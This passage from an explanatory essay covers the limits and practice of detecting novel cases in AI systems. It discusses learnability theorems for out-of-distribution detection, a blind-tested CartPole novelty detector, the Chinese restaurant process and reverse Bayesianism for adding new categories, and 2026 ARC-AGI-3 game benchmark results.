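Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some training method, given enough examples, can bring R as close as we like to the lowest error that any rule available to the program could achieve. The method has to do this for every distribution of known and new cases that the problem allows. The program may still make mistakes, because even the best available rule may make some.

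They prove that if the problem allows every distribution, no method can do this, except for programs too limited to have a real choice between accepting and flagging cases. To see why, suppose 10% of known objects look blurred to a car's sensors, and all new objects do.

| | Error if the program flags blurred objects | Error if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all objects are new | 5% | 50% |
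| One object in 100 is new | 9.9% | 1% |

Flagging is the better rule in the first world, and accepting is better in the second. The training examples contain only known objects, so they look the same in both worlds, and no method can use them to determine which rule to choose.

The example depends on some known and new objects looking alike. Fang and colleagues also consider worlds where known and new objects never look alike, so a perfect rule could separate them. They prove that detection can still be unlearnable in such worlds if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The proof covers programs whose rules have a finite *VC dimension*, as long as any given input is flagged by at least one rule and some rules accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a program's rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is finite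 for a neural network of fixed size with the usual kinds of unit.

They also prove that detection is learnable when, for example, known and new cases never look alike, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the program has a rich enough set of rules. The training data can then eventually include every input that known kinds produce, and the program can flag the rest. A digital camera technically meets the second condition because it can produce only finitely many pictures. But a small grey picture of 100 by 100 points, each with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions, so no training set will ever include them all.

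Another result applies when the known cases can follow only a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can come as close as we like to the lowest error on both the known cases and every permitted kind of new case. A developer can't check this condition without assuming something about what new cases will look like.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible novelty, but a detector may still work on the novelties that actually occur. The same limit applies to people, since someone who has seen only a familiar kind of object will also be fooled by a new kind that looks exactly like it.

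### A blind test

To find out how well detectors work in practice, researchers have to test them on novelties that the developers did not know about. In 2019, DARPA began a programme to do this, called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). One group of researchers built agents for games, simulated tasks and image recognition, and another group secretly made changes to the agents' worlds, including new objects, actions and relations between things.

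In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (2022), Terrance Boult and colleagues describe an agent that had to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulated space with other moving objects. The agent compared what happened with what it had predicted. It used the largest errors from ordinary runs to estimate how large an error could arise by chance, and treated anything larger as a sign of novelty. In blind tests it detected nearly 100% of the novelties that affected its task, and many of those that did not.

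This is strong evidence that an agent can notice changes that nobody described to it, at least in a small world where it can predict ordinary events accurately. The physics of a cart and a pole is so simple that a large prediction error nearly always means something has changed. On a busy street, people often act unpredictably, so a detector has to allow for much larger errors before it raises an alarm. An agent that detects a change doesn't necessarily understand it. Boult's agent tried to identify the type of novelty by checking which of its measurements were unusual, but people had chosen the measurements and defined the types.

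### Making room for a new kind

Once a system has noticed a case that fits nothing, it may need to add a category. Statisticians have a way of leaving room for one in advance, called the *Chinese restaurant process*. It imagines a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer either joins a table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. The tables stand for kinds and the customers for cases. After n cases,

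chance of known kind k = nₖ / (n + a)

chance of a new kind = a / (n + a)

Here nₖ is the number of cases of kind k so far, and a is a positive number that sets how likely new kinds are.

Suppose a car has recorded 60 vehicles, 30 pedestrians and five bicycles on a road, and that a is 5. The next object then has a 60% chance of being a vehicle, 30% a pedestrian, 5% a bicycle and 5% something new. The chance of something new shrinks as the car records more objects, but it never reaches zero. On average, the next 900 objects would include 11 or 12 new kinds. In a variant called the Pitman–Yor process, the chance of a new kind also rises with the number of kinds already found, which suits a world with many rare kinds.

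A different problem arises when nobody has left any room. Suppose the car's designers had considered only three kinds, with chances of about 63.2%, 31.6% and 5.3%, and then realised that people also walk their bicycles across roads. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When someone rules out a possibility, ordinary probability theory scales up the remaining ones and keeps their ratios the same. Karni and Vierø do the opposite when someone adds a possibility. They scale down the old ones and again keep the ratios:

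new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the designers give the new kind 5%, the others fall to 60% for vehicles, 30% for pedestrians and 5% for bicycles, so their ratio remains 12 to 6 to 1. The rule doesn't determine the 5%. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about consistent choice, roughly that learning of a new possibility should not change how a person ranks bets that concern only the old ones.

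This is reasonable if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but it often does. The designers might go back to their recordings and find that three of the five "bicycles" were people walking one. The ratio of pedestrians to bicycles should then rise from 6:1 to 15:1. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, 2021) gives another example. Someone sees his partner slip into his best friend's house and suspects an affair, though he also considers that they may just be good friends. When another friend suggests that the two may be planning his surprise party, he should find an affair less likely relative to mere friendship than he did before.

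Neither method supplies the content of the new concept. The 5% contains no information about what a person walking a bicycle looks like, how fast she moves or whether she may cross the road. Uber's "other" category had the same defect, since the software's only assumption about its members was that they stood still. Programs that sort data with the Chinese restaurant process do describe each new group, but only by features that somebody chose beforehand, such as width and speed. They can find a group of narrow, slow objects, but they can't learn that its members are likely to stop when a driver waves unless someone has recorded that behavior.

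A system could often build the missing concept out of ones it already has. For example, a person walking a bicycle moves at walking pace and can turn in any direction because she is a person, and she is wider than usual because she has a bicycle beside her. A language model that can flag odd scenes on a road has probably learned all this from its training text. The problem is harder when the missing concept is not a combination of old ones, just as electric charge could not be built from mass and distance. Somebody then has to find out by experiment how the new thing behaves.

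### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a machine can find out how something unfamiliar behaves. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, and then use what it has learned on harder levels. People can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a machine that eventually wins by trying everything still scores badly.

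The best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The same day, the model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game.

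| Model | Date, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score shows how much of the remaining difficulty evidently came from Astra losing track of what it had already worked out, much as the taxi model lost its place on the map.

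These results make it hard to argue, as an advocate of built-in structure could have six months earlier, that the games show large models can't learn new rules from a little experience. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail tests whose contents developers keep out of training, since the foundation does not publish the games it uses for these scores. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the test games less novel than they look, but people also come to the test having played other games.

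The games resemble an open world in an important way, because the player has to discover what kinds of things exist. In other ways they are much more closed. Each game has fixed rules and a solution that its designers meant people to find. The designers also relied on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. No new technology or disease adds a rule partway through a game. The player also always knows that the game is unfamiliar, whereas the car in Tempe had to detect that its situation was unfamiliar while driving a road that Uber's fleet had covered thousands of times.

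Mistakes in a game also do little harm. A player can press a button to see what it does, and restart the level if it turns out badly. A taxi that meets flood water on a road could learn how deep it is by driving in, but when one Waymo car did so, the company responded by keeping the others away from such roads.
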